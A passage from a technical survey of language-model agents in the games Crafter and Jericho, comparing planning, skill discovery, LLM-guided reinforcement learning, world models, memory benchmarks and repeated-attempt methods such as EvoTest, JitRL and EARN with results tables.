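| Both | 29.8% | 38.7% |

The first row is good evidence that plans are useful, since both copies learned from identical actions. The plans may have made the actions easier to imitate by giving the reasons for them. The second row shows that reinforcement learning alone did not teach the model to plan well. With both kinds of training, the small model did about as well as the 70B model did at its best planning frequency, and it wrote 85% less text. Unlike the 70B model, however, it had practiced Crafter.

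The trained agent could also follow plans written by a person. With this help, it collected a diamond after about 20 attempts, which it never did alone. On its own, it made mistakes such as trying to make an iron tool with no furnace nearby. A penalty on the length of plans made it plan less without much effect on its score, possibly because it had by then learned to choose good actions without writing out its reasons.

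### Practice tasks from the agent's own play

Imitation requires examples, and someone has to decide what they should teach. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Skill Discovery for Language Agents through Exploration and Iterative Feedback*, let language models create the examples themselves. Their method, EXIF, uses one model to explore the game and another to learn from it:

1. GPT-4o plays 50 games with no goal except to survive.
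2. The software cuts these games into short segments around changes in the player's condition, possessions or surroundings, and keeps the last four steps of each.
3. GPT-4o writes an instruction to fit each segment, such as "collect iron".
4. A smaller model learns to produce the recorded actions when it receives the instruction.
5. The smaller model plays 20 games, and GPT-4o identifies what it still does badly.
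6. GPT-4o explores again with that weakness in mind, and the cycle repeats.

The exploration comes first because a model that invents tasks in advance often proposes impossible ones. GPT-4o proposed cooking raw beef in a furnace and placing a torch in a cave. Both are possible in Minecraft, but Crafter has neither raw beef nor torches. An example counted as valid if the task was possible and the recorded actions matched it. Fewer than 30% of examples were valid when the task was proposed first, compared with 70% when exploration came first.

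Yang and colleagues ran three rounds and then measured average progress over 20 games:

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.6% | 11.4% |
| Tasks proposed in advance | 24.5% | 23.5% |
| Exploration first, no feedback | 26.2% | 27.0% |
| Exploration first, with feedback (EXIF) | 30.4% | 31.9% |

The small models came close to their teacher, GPT-4o, which reached 35.5%. Training clearly improved their scores, but the extra gain from feedback is unclear because each average in the last two rows has a standard error of about 3 points. Having Qwen2.5 7B do both jobs also improved its play, so the method does not depend entirely on copying a stronger model.

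In this study, training raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 11.4% to 31.9%, a gain of about 20 points. But the model scored 25.5% in BALROG without this training, and measured from there the gain would be only about 6 points. Yang and colleagues followed BALROG's way of measuring progress, but differences in the prompt or the exact version of the model could explain the gap between the two starting scores. Some of what the model learned may therefore have been how to respond to this particular prompt.

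The most recent figures also come from Llama 3.1 8B. Wizwand's *Sequential environment decision making on Crafter BALROG protocol*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists scores from May 2026 for MAGE, a method that uses a Claude model as Llama's teacher. The best result over five rounds is 37.9%, compared with 25.5% for Llama alone. But picking the best of several rounds raises a score even if the rounds differ only by luck.

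None of these results comes from one of the strongest models of 2026, so scores between 30% and 39% don't show that language models have reached a limit in Crafter. On Jericho, GPT-6 Astra scored more than four times as high as GPT-4o in the same number of steps. A similar advance in Crafter would not be surprising, but the games differ too much for the Jericho scores to predict its size.

### Comparisons with people and trained agents

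The number of achievements per game is the best basis for comparison. Average progress gives this number directly, and the return is at most 0.9 below it. A return of 12.3 therefore means an average of 12.3 to 13.2 achievements, or 56% to 60% of the 22. The table converts the main results this way.

| Player | Practice in Crafter | Achievements unlocked per game |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | Several hours | 63% |
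| AgentKit | None | 58–62% |
| SPRING with GPT-4 | None | 56–60% |
| DreamerV3 | 1 million steps | 53–57% |
| DreamerV2 | 1 million steps | 41–45% |
| GPT-4o in BALROG | None | 33% |
| Rainbow | 1 million steps | 23–27% |
| PPO | 1 million steps | 19–23% |
| Random actions | None | 10–14% |

On this measure, the two elaborate GPT-4 agents were close to the human experts, and GPT-4o in BALROG fell between Rainbow and DreamerV2. The untrained models in Yang and colleagues' study scored about 11%, no better than random. The conditions differed, however, because the people and the trained agents saw the screen, while the language models read a description and some of the rules. The human experts may also not have been trying to unlock everything. With far more practice, trained agents do much better than any player in the table, as PPO did after a billion steps in Craftax-Classic.

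Crafter scores are harder to compare because early failures lower a trained agent's score, while playing few games tends to lower a language model's.

SmartPlay defines "score" differently again, as the number of achievements unlocked so far, summed over every step of the game. A player with 10 achievements who survives another 100 steps without unlocking anything gains 1,000 points. GPT-4 scored 26% to 32% as much as SmartPlay's human players, but this does not mean that it unlocked that share of their achievements. The human figure comes from three people who knew the game well and played it once each.

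Yang and colleagues tested each skill separately, gave the agent the items it needed, and counted a skill as learned if the agent succeeded in at least half of ten attempts. By this measure, the agent had learned 14 or 15 of 22 skills after training. That count isn't directly comparable to the human average of 13.9 achievements per game, because an agent that can mine iron when it starts with a stone pickaxe may still never make that pickaxe in a full game.

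## Language models that guide agents trained in Crafter

A language model can also set goals in Crafter while a much smaller network chooses the actions. About every hundred steps, the language model suggests a goal such as "collect iron", and the network learns from reward how to achieve it. The network's policy becomes π(a | o, g), the probability of action a given the observation o and the goal g. This method needs far fewer calls to the language model than SPRING, which made nine for every action.

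Three methods from 2025 use language models to guide agents trained in Crafter, and they score around 30 after 5 million steps. Accurate advice seems to help, but agents with a good world model and no language model have scored higher with the same amount of training or less.

### How the advice reaches the agent

The advice can take the form of extra reward. In ELLM, which Du, Watkins and colleagues introduced in 2023, a language model suggests goals that suit the agent's current situation, and the agent earns a bonus for achieving them. For example, an agent beside a tree might earn a bonus for cutting wood. An agent that receives advice only as reward can play without the language model once training ends.

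The network can also receive the advice as input. AdaRefiner, by Zhang and Lu (2024), uses one language model to interpret feedback on how well the agent has understood and carried out earlier goals, and another to choose new ones. A text encoder turns each goal into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. The network receives this list along with its observation, and has to learn from experience what to do when it receives the numbers for "collect iron". This may be why text goals brought little benefit during the first 2 million steps of a preliminary experiment in *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning*.

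A third option is a structured plan, in which several subgoals follow in a sensible order.

### Plans based on a graph of subgoals

Fan, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning*, check each plan against the game's rules before the agent receives it. They first had the language model DeepSeek-V3 read Hafner's paper and part of Crafter's source code and produce a graph of 22 subgoals, with links showing what each one requires. Some requirements must all be met, such as wood and a table for a wood sword, while others are alternatives, such as the three kinds of sword that help defeat a zombie.

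During training, a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, makes a new plan every 100 steps, or sooner if the agent has finished the last one:

1. As the "actor", it reads a description of the screen and proposes three plans of three subgoals each.
2. As the "critic", it checks whether each subgoal is possible, ranks the plans and decides whether the best one needs changes.
3. As the "refiner", it makes any changes.
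4. The network receives the embedded plan together with the screen's pixels.
5. A program compares successive descriptions of the game to detect completed subgoals. The agent earns an extra 0.2 the first time it completes each subgoal in a plan.

The planner also receives the agent's success rate for each subgoal, which is the number of times the agent achieved it divided by the number of times a plan included it. If 50 plans have included iron and the agent has collected it 5 times, the rate is 10%. The planner favors subgoals with higher rates, so the plans get harder as the agent improves.

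The agent had a Crafter score of 17.6 and a return of 11.1 after 1 million steps, and 29.6 and 13.3 after 5 million. Fan and colleagues also removed parts of the system and trained each version for 1 million steps:

| Version | Crafter score | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 17.6 | 11.1 |
| No extra reward for subgoals | 16.1 | 10.5 |
| One model call instead of three roles | 15.4 | 10.4 |
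| PPO with no language model | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| No subgoal graph | 14.8 | 9.8 |
| Random choice among the proposed plans | 14.0 | 9.9 |
| No critic | 13.9 | 10.1 |
| No information about the game's rules | 13.1 | 9.7 |

The last four versions all use a language model, yet they score no higher than PPO without one. The standard deviations are between 1 and 2 points, so the order of neighboring rows is uncertain. Still, the pattern suggests that the plans help the agent only when something keeps them accurate.

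Replacing Qwen3-8B with versions up to about 30 times as large made little difference, probably because the graph already supplies most of what a larger model would add. But the graph requires a written description of the rules, which Fan and colleagues acknowledge is a limitation.

### Testing cause and effect

In *Causal-aware Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the agent corrects the language model's account of the rules. Llama 3 8B reads descriptions of the game and proposes causal links, such as "tree → wood" and "tree → stone". The second is wrong because stone comes from mining.

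To test a link, the researchers' software creates a small world for the purpose. For "tree → wood", it places trees around the agent, has the agent chop one, and checks whether the amount of wood changes. In the paper's notation, the test compares two probabilities:

P(wood | do(tree)) and P(wood | tree)

Here do(tree) means the agent acts on the tree. If acting on it doesn't affect the wood, the link is false. The language model then uses the corrected graph to choose goals. The agent also earns extra reward when the embedding of its observation is close to the embedding of its goal. This could reward an agent for standing near a tree without cutting it, although the game's own reward for collecting wood would partly correct for that.

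This method scored 18.9 after 1 million steps and 33.6 after 5 million. Chen and colleagues do not report the return. At 1 million steps, removing the initial graph lowered the score to 14.9, and removing the corrections lowered it to 14.7. PPO alone scored 15.6. As in the previous study, agents given unreliable advice did no better than agents given none.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. When Fan and colleagues ran the method with Qwen3-8B, it scored 13.2 after 1 million steps and 27.7 after 5 million, almost 6 points lower each time. At 1 million steps, it scored slightly lower than their PPO agent.

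### Goals written as code

SGRL, the method in *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning*, avoids most language-model calls by having DeepSeek-R1 write a Python function that takes a description of the game and returns three goals with priority weights. The function runs on its own, and a language model revises the weights every 2 million steps.

DeepSeek-V3 also selects which of the 17 actions are relevant to each goal, and the software stores its answer for reuse. For "mine iron", the relevant actions are the four moves and "interact". A filter, which allows every action at the start of training, gradually tightens until only the relevant actions remain 40% of the way through. It then loosens until 80%, and allows every action for the rest of training.

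| Craftax-Classic, 5 million steps | Crafter score | Return | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGRL | 33.8 | 13.0 | 1,850 |
| AdaRefiner | 28.5 | 12.3 | 30 |
| ELLM | 28.4 | 12.2 | 90 |
| PPO with no language model | 24.8 | 11.9 | 13,530 |

SGRL's return is only 1.1 higher than PPO's, or about one achievement per game. Its lead in the Crafter score is larger because it reached rare achievements, including its first diamond after about 3.7 million steps. The gains from ELLM and AdaRefiner are small enough that they could be due to chance, since PPO's score had a standard deviation of 5.7 between runs.

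After 10 million steps, SGRL had a score of 43.9 and a return of 14.9. Without the priority weights, the score was 35.3, and without the action filter it was 40.0. A filter that never loosened gave a score of 38.5, although it had done as well as the full method at 5 million steps. Strict advice seems to help early in training but hinder the agent later.

The speeds in the table are a strong argument against frequent advice in a fast simulator. At these rates, 5 million steps take almost two days with AdaRefiner and about 45 minutes with SGRL. PPO could run about 37 million steps in those 45 minutes. Advice is more likely to be worth the time it takes where practice is slow or expensive.

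*Goal-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead fine-tunes the planner, starting from Qwen3-VL-8B, which accepts images. Its scores and standard deviations for PPO and AdaRefiner are identical to those in the table, so they are probably copied and should not count as a replication.

### Trained agents without a language model

World models have improved a great deal since DreamerV2. In *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (2025), Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues trained an agent on Craftax-Classic for 1 million steps. It earned 67.4% of the maximum reward, a return of about 14.8, compared with 65.0% for human experts and 53.2% for DreamerV3. The agent trained on both real games and games simulated by its world model, which divides the screen into patches and predicts all the patches of the next screen together. *Identifiable Token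 Correspondence for World Models* (2026) builds on this world model and changes how it makes predictions.

EMERALD, the agent in *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers*, trained on Crafter's pixels for 10 million steps. DreamerV3 compresses each screen into a single vector and can lose small details such as diamonds and arrows. EMERALD keeps a 4 × 4 grid of codes, which preserves more information about what is on the screen and where. Its world model predicts the whole grid at once, then revises the least certain parts, taking three rounds in total. The agent learns from 15-step sequences generated by the world model.

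EMERALD had a Crafter score of 58.1 and a return of 16.8. A version with a single vector in place of the grid scored 31.8, so seeing the details clearly accounts for much of the result. The largest difference from earlier agents is in the iron tools:

| Achievement | DreamerV3 (largest version) | EMERALD | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect iron | 32.6% | 71.2% | 53% |
| Make iron pickaxe | 0.0% | 41.5% | 26% |
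| Make iron sword | 0.0% | 41.6% | 22% |
| Collect diamond | 0.0% | 0.5% | 12% |
| Eat plant | 0.8% | 0.1% | 8% |

If EMERALD had never made either iron tool, it would have scored about 41, close to the 42.5 of the next best agent in the study. EMERALD scored higher overall than the human experts, who scored 50.5, but the experts found diamonds and ate plants far more often.

With much more training, an agent can almost solve the game. A 2026 revision of *CrafterDojo* reports an agent that scored 97.3 and earned 96.1% of the maximum reward after 10 billion steps. The agent received the exact state of the nearby world instead of pixels, and lost 10 points of reward whenever it died. Crafter's own penalty for death is very small, and the added penalty kept the agent playing long enough to find diamonds and grow plants.

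### Which rankings hold

The table puts the main results together. "Text" means that a language model receives a description of the game.

| Agent | Game | Steps | Text or pixels | Crafter score | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with no advice, Fan and colleagues | Crafter | 1 million | Pixels | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| Subgoal graph | Crafter | 1 million | Both | 17.6 | 11.1 |
| Causal-aware model | Crafter | 1 million | Text for planning | 18.9 | Not reported |
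| Dedieu and colleagues' world model | Craftax-Classic | 1 million | Pixels | 31.8 | 14.8–15.3 |
| Subgoal graph | Crafter | 5 million | Both | 29.6 | 13.3 |
| Causal-aware model | Crafter | 5 million | Text for planning | 33.6 | Not reported |
| SGRL | Crafter | 5 million | Text for planning | 30.5 | 12.7 |
| SGRL | Craftax-Classic | 10 million | Text for planning | 43.9 | 14.9 |
| DreamerV3 (largest version) | Crafter | 10 million | Pixels | 39.6 | 15.4 |
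| EMERALD | Crafter | 10 million | Pixels | 58.1 | 16.8 |

The score of 31.8 and the higher return for Dedieu and colleagues' agent come from *CrafterDojo*.

The best world-model agents learn more from each step than the advised agents. On Craftax-Classic, SGRL needed 10 million steps to reach the return that Dedieu and colleagues reached in 1 million. The advised agents also had help from written information about the rules, which the world-model agents had to discover. None of the three 2025 methods adds its advice to one of these stronger agents, so it is still unclear whether a language model could improve them.

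The ranking of the three advice methods is much less certain. Their scores on Crafter after 5 million steps are within 4 points of each other. Each study found its own method best, and the causal-aware method's score depends heavily on who ran it.

Comparisons with PPO need care because its reported scores vary widely. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) reports a PPO score of 4.8 after 1 million steps, close to Hafner's original 4.6. Chen and colleagues list 15.6 for PPO with a different image-processing network. That difference of about 11 points is larger than the 3 points that advice added in either study at 1 million steps.

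The studies also score agents at different stages. Fan and colleagues use episodes played during training, as Hafner did, while EMERALD's success rates come from 256 games played after training. This difference probably explains some of EMERALD's lead over agents scored during training, but not its ability to make iron tools.

### CrafText and written instructions

Crafter always has the same 22 achievements, so an agent can learn to play it without understanding a word. Volovikova, Gorbov and colleagues (2025), in *CrafText Benchmark*, add written instructions to Craftax-Classic and Craftax. There are 3,924 instructions of four kinds:

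- **Achievements**, such as making a stone pickaxe, sometimes in combination
- **Conditions**, such as gathering two stones before making a sword
- **Locations**, such as placing a table two steps to the left of a lake
- **Building**, such as making a square out of nine stones

The researchers wrote programs that check whether the agent has done what the instruction asks, and GPT-4 wrote several wordings for each goal. The agent earns 1 point for completing the instruction. Ordinary achievements earn a fiftieth of their usual reward.

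One test uses new wordings of goals from training, and another uses new combinations of familiar objects. In the second test, for example, an agent that has learned to place stones and to build a square out of plants might have to build a square out of stones.

Volovikova and colleagues trained four agents for 48 hours each on the medium-difficulty tasks:

| Agent | Training instructions | New wordings | New goals |
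|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the instruction | 40% | 36% | 22% |
| PPO with a plan written by GPT-4 | 45% | 35% | 28% |
| FiLM, in which the text adjusts how the network processes the image | 43% | 35% | 26% |
| Dynalang, which uses a world model | 15% | 5% | 10% |

For the first three agents, new goals were much harder than new wordings. GPT-4's plans helped with new goals, probably by breaking them into familiar steps. They did not help with new wordings, perhaps because a reworded instruction can lead GPT-4 to write a plan unlike those the agent trained on. Dynalang's poor result is only weak evidence against world models, because Dynalang is slower and so got less practice in 48 hours.

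The two tests measure whether an agent can connect language to its actions, which an ordinary Crafter score does not measure. They are less informative about how people give instructions, because GPT-4 wrote the wordings.

Volovikova and colleagues suggest adjusting plans according to how the agent performs. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this by training the language model on the results of its plans. For an instruction q, it compares a preferred plan x⁺ with a less preferred plan x⁻ and reduces the following loss:

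loss = −log σ(β × [log π(x⁺ | q) − log π(x⁻ | q)])

Here π is the probability that the language model assigns to a plan, σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the difference affects the loss. The loss falls as the preferred plan becomes more likely relative to the other.

### CrafterDojo and the separation of planning from action

Minecraft researchers can train agents on large collections of gameplay videos, but Crafter had no similar collection until *CrafterDojo* provided 20,000 recorded games. The games average 7,887 steps and were played by two expert agents, each trained for 10 billion steps. One expert learned mainly to survive and unlock achievements, and the other also earned reward for gathering items. A program labels short clips with captions such as "place stone to build shelter", and a language model paraphrases the captions.

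The suite includes three models trained on this material:

- **C-VPT** learns from pixels to copy the experts' actions. It scored 97.7, about the same as the experts.
- **C-CLIP** matches video clips with descriptions.
- **C-Steve-1** follows short written instructions, such as "make stone sword".

C-VPT learned from about 158 million steps of expert play, so its score is not comparable with those of agents that started from scratch. The recordings of that play are more useful for studying how an agent follows instructions, or for giving a new agent basic skills.

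The variety of the captions mattered. C-CLIP ranked the right caption among its top five choices 83.6% of the time on ten kinds of description that it had not seen in training, compared with 31.8% when it was trained without the rewritten captions.

CrafterDojo also lets researchers change the planner and the player separately. It tested several combinations, giving each 300 steps to make an iron tool and 500 to find a diamond, starting with nothing. The language-model planner and SPRING both used Qwen3.5-27B.

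| Planner | Player | Iron pickaxe | Iron sword | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | C-Steve-1 | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| None | SPRING | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Language model | C-Steve-1 | 22% | 41% | 7% |
| Hand-written rules | SPRING | 5% | 7% | 0% |
| Hand-written rules | C-Steve-1 | 44% | 46% | 7% |

C-Steve-1 could carry out single steps but needed a planner to put them in order. With the same hand-written planner, it made an iron pickaxe almost nine times as often as SPRING, so carrying out the plan accounted for much of SPRING's difficulty. The hand-written planner also did better than the language model on the pickaxe. The language model's plans sometimes followed Minecraft's rules and misused tables and furnaces, which in Crafter stay where the player puts them.

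The low diamond rates are partly due to the 500-step limit. The expert agent took a median of 712 steps to find a diamond, so even a very good player would often fail to find one in time.

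## Memory and learning from repeated attempts, tested in both games

The language models in earlier studies often lost track of their games, and game scores measure this only indirectly. *EMemBench* tests memory directly by asking an agent questions about a game it has just played. Three recent methods, EvoTest, JitRL and EARN, let a frozen model play a game many times and use records of its earlier attempts to do better. All three raise scores, but mostly in games that restart identically, where an agent can improve just by repeating the commands that worked.

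### Questions about the agent's own game

*EMemBench* tests each agent with questions about its own playthrough, so the questions differ between agents. The agent first plays for up to 200 steps in one of 15 Jericho games or on one of five Crafter maps. Software logs each observation and action, along with game data that the agent never sees, such as a map of the whole world. The software then generates about 80 questions from this log, which the same agent must answer.

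The questions come from small programs called templates. For example, one template asks how many of some item the player was carrying at a certain step:

1. The program searches the log for a step and an item that would make a sensible question.
2. It fills in the blanks, for example with "wood swords" and "step 120".
3. It looks up the answer in the game's own data.
4. A language model may reword the question. If the new wording changes a number or a game term, the software keeps the original.

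Nobody has to write or check the answers by hand. Some questions are deliberately unanswerable, such as asking when the agent first collected a diamond in a game where it never found one. The correct reply to these questions is "not answerable".

The table gives an example of each type from Crafter. The agents' figures are the best result any agent achieved on each type, so no single agent did this well on every type. The last column shows results for people who could consult the log.

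| Type | Example | Text games | Crafter | People, text games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | How many wood swords did you have at step 120? | 76.7% | 63.0% | 80.6% |
| Multi-hop | What did you do four steps before you first slept? | 35.7% | 45.1% | 59.4% |
| Induction | What was your longest unbroken run of upward moves? | 34.2% | 20.2% | 53.9% |
| Spatial | In which direction was the nearest lake at step 103? | 50.4% | 24.3% | 54.9% |
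| Temporal | Did your food fall below 7 before you first collected wood? | 70.1% | 46.5% | 76.0% |
| Logical | What caused your death? | 65.8% | 44.7% | 47.4% |
| Adversarial | When did you first collect a diamond? (It never happened.) | 92.1% | 74.7% | 74.3% |

The best overall accuracy was 51.9% in the text games and 43.8% in Crafter. The researchers identify induction and spatial questions as the main weaknesses, a pattern that is clearest in Crafter. In the text games, the best agent came close to people on spatial questions, and multi-hop questions were harder.

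Induction questions are hard because the agent must combine many small pieces of evidence. To find its longest run of upward moves, it may have to check 200 actions, and missing one can make the answer wrong. A few lines of code could find the answer in the log, so this weakness would matter less for an agent that can run programs.

The researchers also read through the agents' mistakes. Some agents confused trying with succeeding, for example by counting how often they had chopped at a tree instead of how much wood they had collected. Others worked out the right value in their explanation and then gave a different answer.

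An agent can score high on adversarial questions without having a good memory. The agent that scored 92.1% on them scored only 8.7% on multi-hop questions. It probably replied "not answerable" too often, which is correct when a question asks about an event that never took place.

### When a memory system helps

The simplest agents in the study answered questions with the full log of their game in the prompt. Others used a memory system, which saves notes during play and retrieves a few of them for each question. Mem0 extracts important facts and merges duplicates. LangMem offers similar tools for storing and retrieving information. A-MEM writes notes, links related ones and revises old notes as new ones arrive. Only A-MEM could be used in Crafter, because the other two cannot take in images.

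| Model and game | Log in the prompt | Mem0 | LangMem | A-MEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, text games | 49.7% | 36.3% | 48.8% | 49.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, text games | 40.8% | 35.2% | 49.0% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, text games | 44.9% | 41.4% | 42.2% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.1, Crafter | 43.8% | – | – | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, Crafter | 35.2% | – | – | 36.3% |
| InternVL3.5-38B, Crafter | 32.0% | – | – | 34.9% |

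A-MEM helped the two smaller models in the text games by 7 to 11 percentage points but made almost no difference to GPT-5.1. A strong model can find most of what it needs in a long log, and A-MEM's notes may leave out details. With A-MEM, GPT-5.1's accuracy on single-hop questions fell from 76.7% to 51.4%. In Crafter, A-MEM raised or lowered accuracy by less than 3 points. GPT-5.1's accuracy there had a standard deviation of 4.5 points between maps, so its small drop could easily be due to chance.

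Each agent in these comparisons answers questions about a different game, which is a weakness, so the researchers ran a second test. GPT-4.1 played each text game once, and every agent answered the same questions about GPT-4.1's game. GPT-5.1 did better with the log in its prompt than it had on its own games, while LangMem and A-MEM did worse than they had on theirs. The researchers suggest that a finished log suits a model that can read it all at once, while a memory system works best when it saves information during play.

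Game length could also explain part of the difference, because agents with memory systems were less accurate after long games. LangMem's accuracy averaged 56.9% for games that ended early and 46.9% for those that reached 200 steps. An agent whose own games were short would therefore have had easier questions. The test with a shared history compares memory systems more fairly, although a real agent would normally have to remember its own actions.

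Results from conversation tests may not carry over to games. On LoCoMo, which uses long conversations, the three memory systems raised accuracy on questions about time by 17 to 35 points. In the text games, they lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy on such questions by 7 to 14 points. The order of events in a conversation is often clear from a few facts, but in a game it can depend on individual steps that condensed notes leave out.

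### People with and without the log

Eleven people also played the text games and answered questions about their own play. They were right 65.6% of the time when they could consult the log and 23.2% of the time from memory alone. Three of them did the same in Crafter and were right 59.2% of the time with the log and 15.8% from memory.

The low scores from memory are unsurprising, since few people would remember what they were carrying at step 120 of a 40-minute game. On the text games, they gave no answer to about half of the questions and got 48% of the rest right.

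The 65.6% is the better comparison for a model with the log in its prompt, but it is not an upper limit. People had only 60 seconds per question, and on five games their accuracy rose to 71.6% with three minutes. Some of their games were also longer than the agents'. One question concerned step 334, while the agents always stopped by step 200.

*EMemBench* does not test whether a better memory leads to better play, which would require an agent to play again. In GPT-5.1's five Crafter games, recall was generally better when the model had unlocked more achievements, but this may be because eventful games are easier to ask about and remember.

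### Fifty attempts at the same game

*EvoTest* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has agents play the same text adventure 50 times in a row, with up to 110 steps per attempt. Each attempt starts from the same position, but the agent can keep what it has learned. Agents are judged by their average normalized score over all 50 attempts, so learning early raises the result, as does scoring well in the final attempts.

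Their own method, also called EvoTest, uses two language models. The first plays the game. After each attempt, the second reads the whole transcript and rewrites four parts of the harness:

- **The prompt**, which gives the player its strategy.
- **The memory**, which lists commands that earned points and the situations in which they worked, along with actions that led nowhere.
- **The settings**, such as the temperature, which controls how varied the player's choices are.
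- **The tools**, including a short program that summarizes the player's progress and a rule for when to consult the memory.

A rewrite can make the player worse, so EvoTest does not always use the newest version. It gives each candidate version a value and uses the highest:

value = average score so far + β × √(log N / (1 + n))

Here N is the number of attempts so far, n is the number that used this version, and β controls how strongly EvoTest favors versions it has rarely tried. If a new version does badly, its average falls and EvoTest can return to the previous one. Without this rule, the average score on *Detective* fell from 94% to 68%.

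In *All Quiet on the Library Front*, for example, the prompt begins as one sentence telling the model to explore and examine objects. In the first attempt, the player finds a biography it needs but gets stuck at the library's security gates. The next prompts explain how to get the book. By the twelfth attempt, the prompt tells the player to ask a technician about the gates, which earns no points but makes a later step possible. The last prompt also warns against a command that traps the player in endless questions from the game's parser.

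In the main results, Gemini 2.5 Flash is the player and OpenAI's o3 rewrites the harness. EvoPrompt, which changes only the prompt, and a similar method are the strongest competing methods.

| Game | No learning | Reflexion | EvoPrompt | EvoTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Detective* | 21% | 58% | 65% | 94% |
| *All Quiet on the Library Front* | 15% | 41% | 48% | 77% |
| *Zork I* | 3% | 9% | 10% | 14% |
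| *Zork III* | 5% | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| *Balances* | 11% | 30% | 24% | 32% |
| *Temple* | 8% | 29% | 27% | 31% |
| Average | 11% | 32% | 34% | 47% |

EvoTest did best on every game, but most of its lead comes from the first two. On the other four it averaged 28%, compared with 23% for both Reflexion and EvoPrompt. The 110-step limit partly explains the low score on *Zork I*, where most of the points come later.

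EvoTest did so well on *Detective* largely because the second model is instructed to write a step-by-step walkthrough from the actions that earned points or were needed to progress. When He and colleagues replaced these instructions with a general request to analyze the attempt and improve the prompt, the score fell from 94% to 65%, the same as EvoPrompt's.

### Changing the probability of each command

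Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning*, use numbers where EvoTest uses written advice. Their method, JitRL, applies the logic of reinforcement learning without changing the model's parameters:

1. After each attempt, a language model gives every action a score, r, for how much it helped.
2. The software calculates the return that followed each action, G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the action's own score and r₂ is the next one. In Jericho, γ is 0.5, so each later score counts half as much as the one before it.
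3. It stores the situation, the action and the return.
4. In later attempts, it looks up the ten most similar situations. V is their average return, and Q(a) is the average return of those in which the agent chose action a. The difference, A(a) = Q(a) − V, shows whether a did better than usual.
5. It divides these differences by the largest of them, ignoring the sign, so that they lie between −1 and 1. It then shifts the model's probabilities:

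new probability of a ∝ old probability of a × exp(β × A(a))

Here β controls the size of the shift. Actions without a record sometimes get a bonus, which encourages the agent to try them.

One of the paper's examples is the Loud Room in *Zork I*, where noise prevents the player from taking a platinum bar. Typing "echo" quiets the room. Suppose the model gives "take platinum bar" a probability of 75% and "echo" 25%. With invented returns of 0 and −2 for taking the bar and 4 and 6 for "echo", V is 2. The average returns for the two actions are −1 and 5, so they differ from V by −3 and 3, which become −1 and 1. If β is 1, the probability of "echo" rises to 71%.

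Li and colleagues prove that the formula gives the best balance between choosing better actions and staying close to the model's original preferences. But the benefit depends on the estimates of A, which could be wrong if the language model misjudged which actions had helped.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash, JitRL averaged 53.0 points on *Zork I* over 50 attempts and scored 69 on the last one. EvoTest averaged 46.8 and scored 54 on its last attempt, while the same model without learning averaged 8.5. JitRL also scored highest on the other two games, *Zork III* and *All Quiet on the Library Front*. JitRL can only choose from Jericho's list of valid actions.

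Li and colleagues also compare JitRL with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's parameters. GRPO averaged 40.7 on *Zork I* after they adjusted its settings. They compare this with JitRL's 53.0, but that score came from a different model. With Qwen3-32B, the model used for GRPO, JitRL averaged 42.1, which is almost the same as GRPO. The important difference is that GRPO needed 3,200 attempts, while JitRL needed 50.

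### How EARN gives credit for new progress

JitRL can keep favoring actions that earn the same points every time. In *Zork I*, an agent that always reaches the cellar has good reason to repeat the commands that got it there, but those commands will not take it any further. *Actions Should Earn Their Credit* (Sun, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with EARN, which gives much more credit for exceeding a score the agent already reaches regularly.

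EARN works as follows:

1. **Set the mark to beat.** This is the highest score that the agent has reached in at least two of its last five attempts. If those attempts reached 10, 12, 10, 15 and 12 points, the mark is 12. The single 15 does not count yet because it may have been luck. The mark never goes down.
2. **Choose the best of five.** After every five attempts, EARN selects the one with the highest score and gives credit to the actions that led to its points.
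3. **Give more credit for new progress.** In a sequence of L actions that ends by earning points, the action in position i receives 0.5 + 0.5 × i/L if the new score is above the mark, but only 0.02 × i/L if it is not.
4. **Learn from the other attempts too.** EARN also gives each action a second kind of credit after every attempt, based on what happened later in that attempt. This counts for less once there is enough credit of the first kind.
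5. **Shift the probabilities.** The model proposes five actions and says how confident it is in each. EARN combines the two kinds of credit and adjusts the probabilities with the same type of formula as JitRL.
6. **Replay the best route.** In the last four attempts, EARN carries out the commands from its best stored attempt. Before each one, it checks that the current situation matches the recorded one and that the action is available. If a check fails, it stops replaying and returns to step 5 for the rest of the attempt.

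Suppose an agent regularly reaches 35 points in *Zork I* by entering the cellar. In one attempt, it also takes the painting four commands later, for 4 more points. Those four commands receive credits of 0.625, 0.75, 0.875 and 1, while the commands that brought it to the cellar receive at most 0.02 each. The early commands are still necessary, but the agent already gives them reliably. The larger credits encourage it to continue from the cellar to the painting.

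An agent can replay just part of an earlier attempt. In one game of *Zork: The Undiscovered Underground* ("ZTUU"), EARN replayed 22 commands and earned 12 points. The next check failed, so the model went back to choosing its own actions and finished with 22 points. GLoW also replays recorded commands, but uses them to reach a promising position and start exploring from there.

### EARN's results in both games

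Sun and colleagues compared EARN with five other methods, all using the same frozen model, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters. Their main measure is Last-4, the average score over the last four attempts. The table gives the results on Jericho after 50 attempts of up to 50 steps each. The last column shows the results when the model simply had the transcripts of earlier attempts in its prompt.

| Game | EARN | JitRL | EvoTest | Past transcripts |
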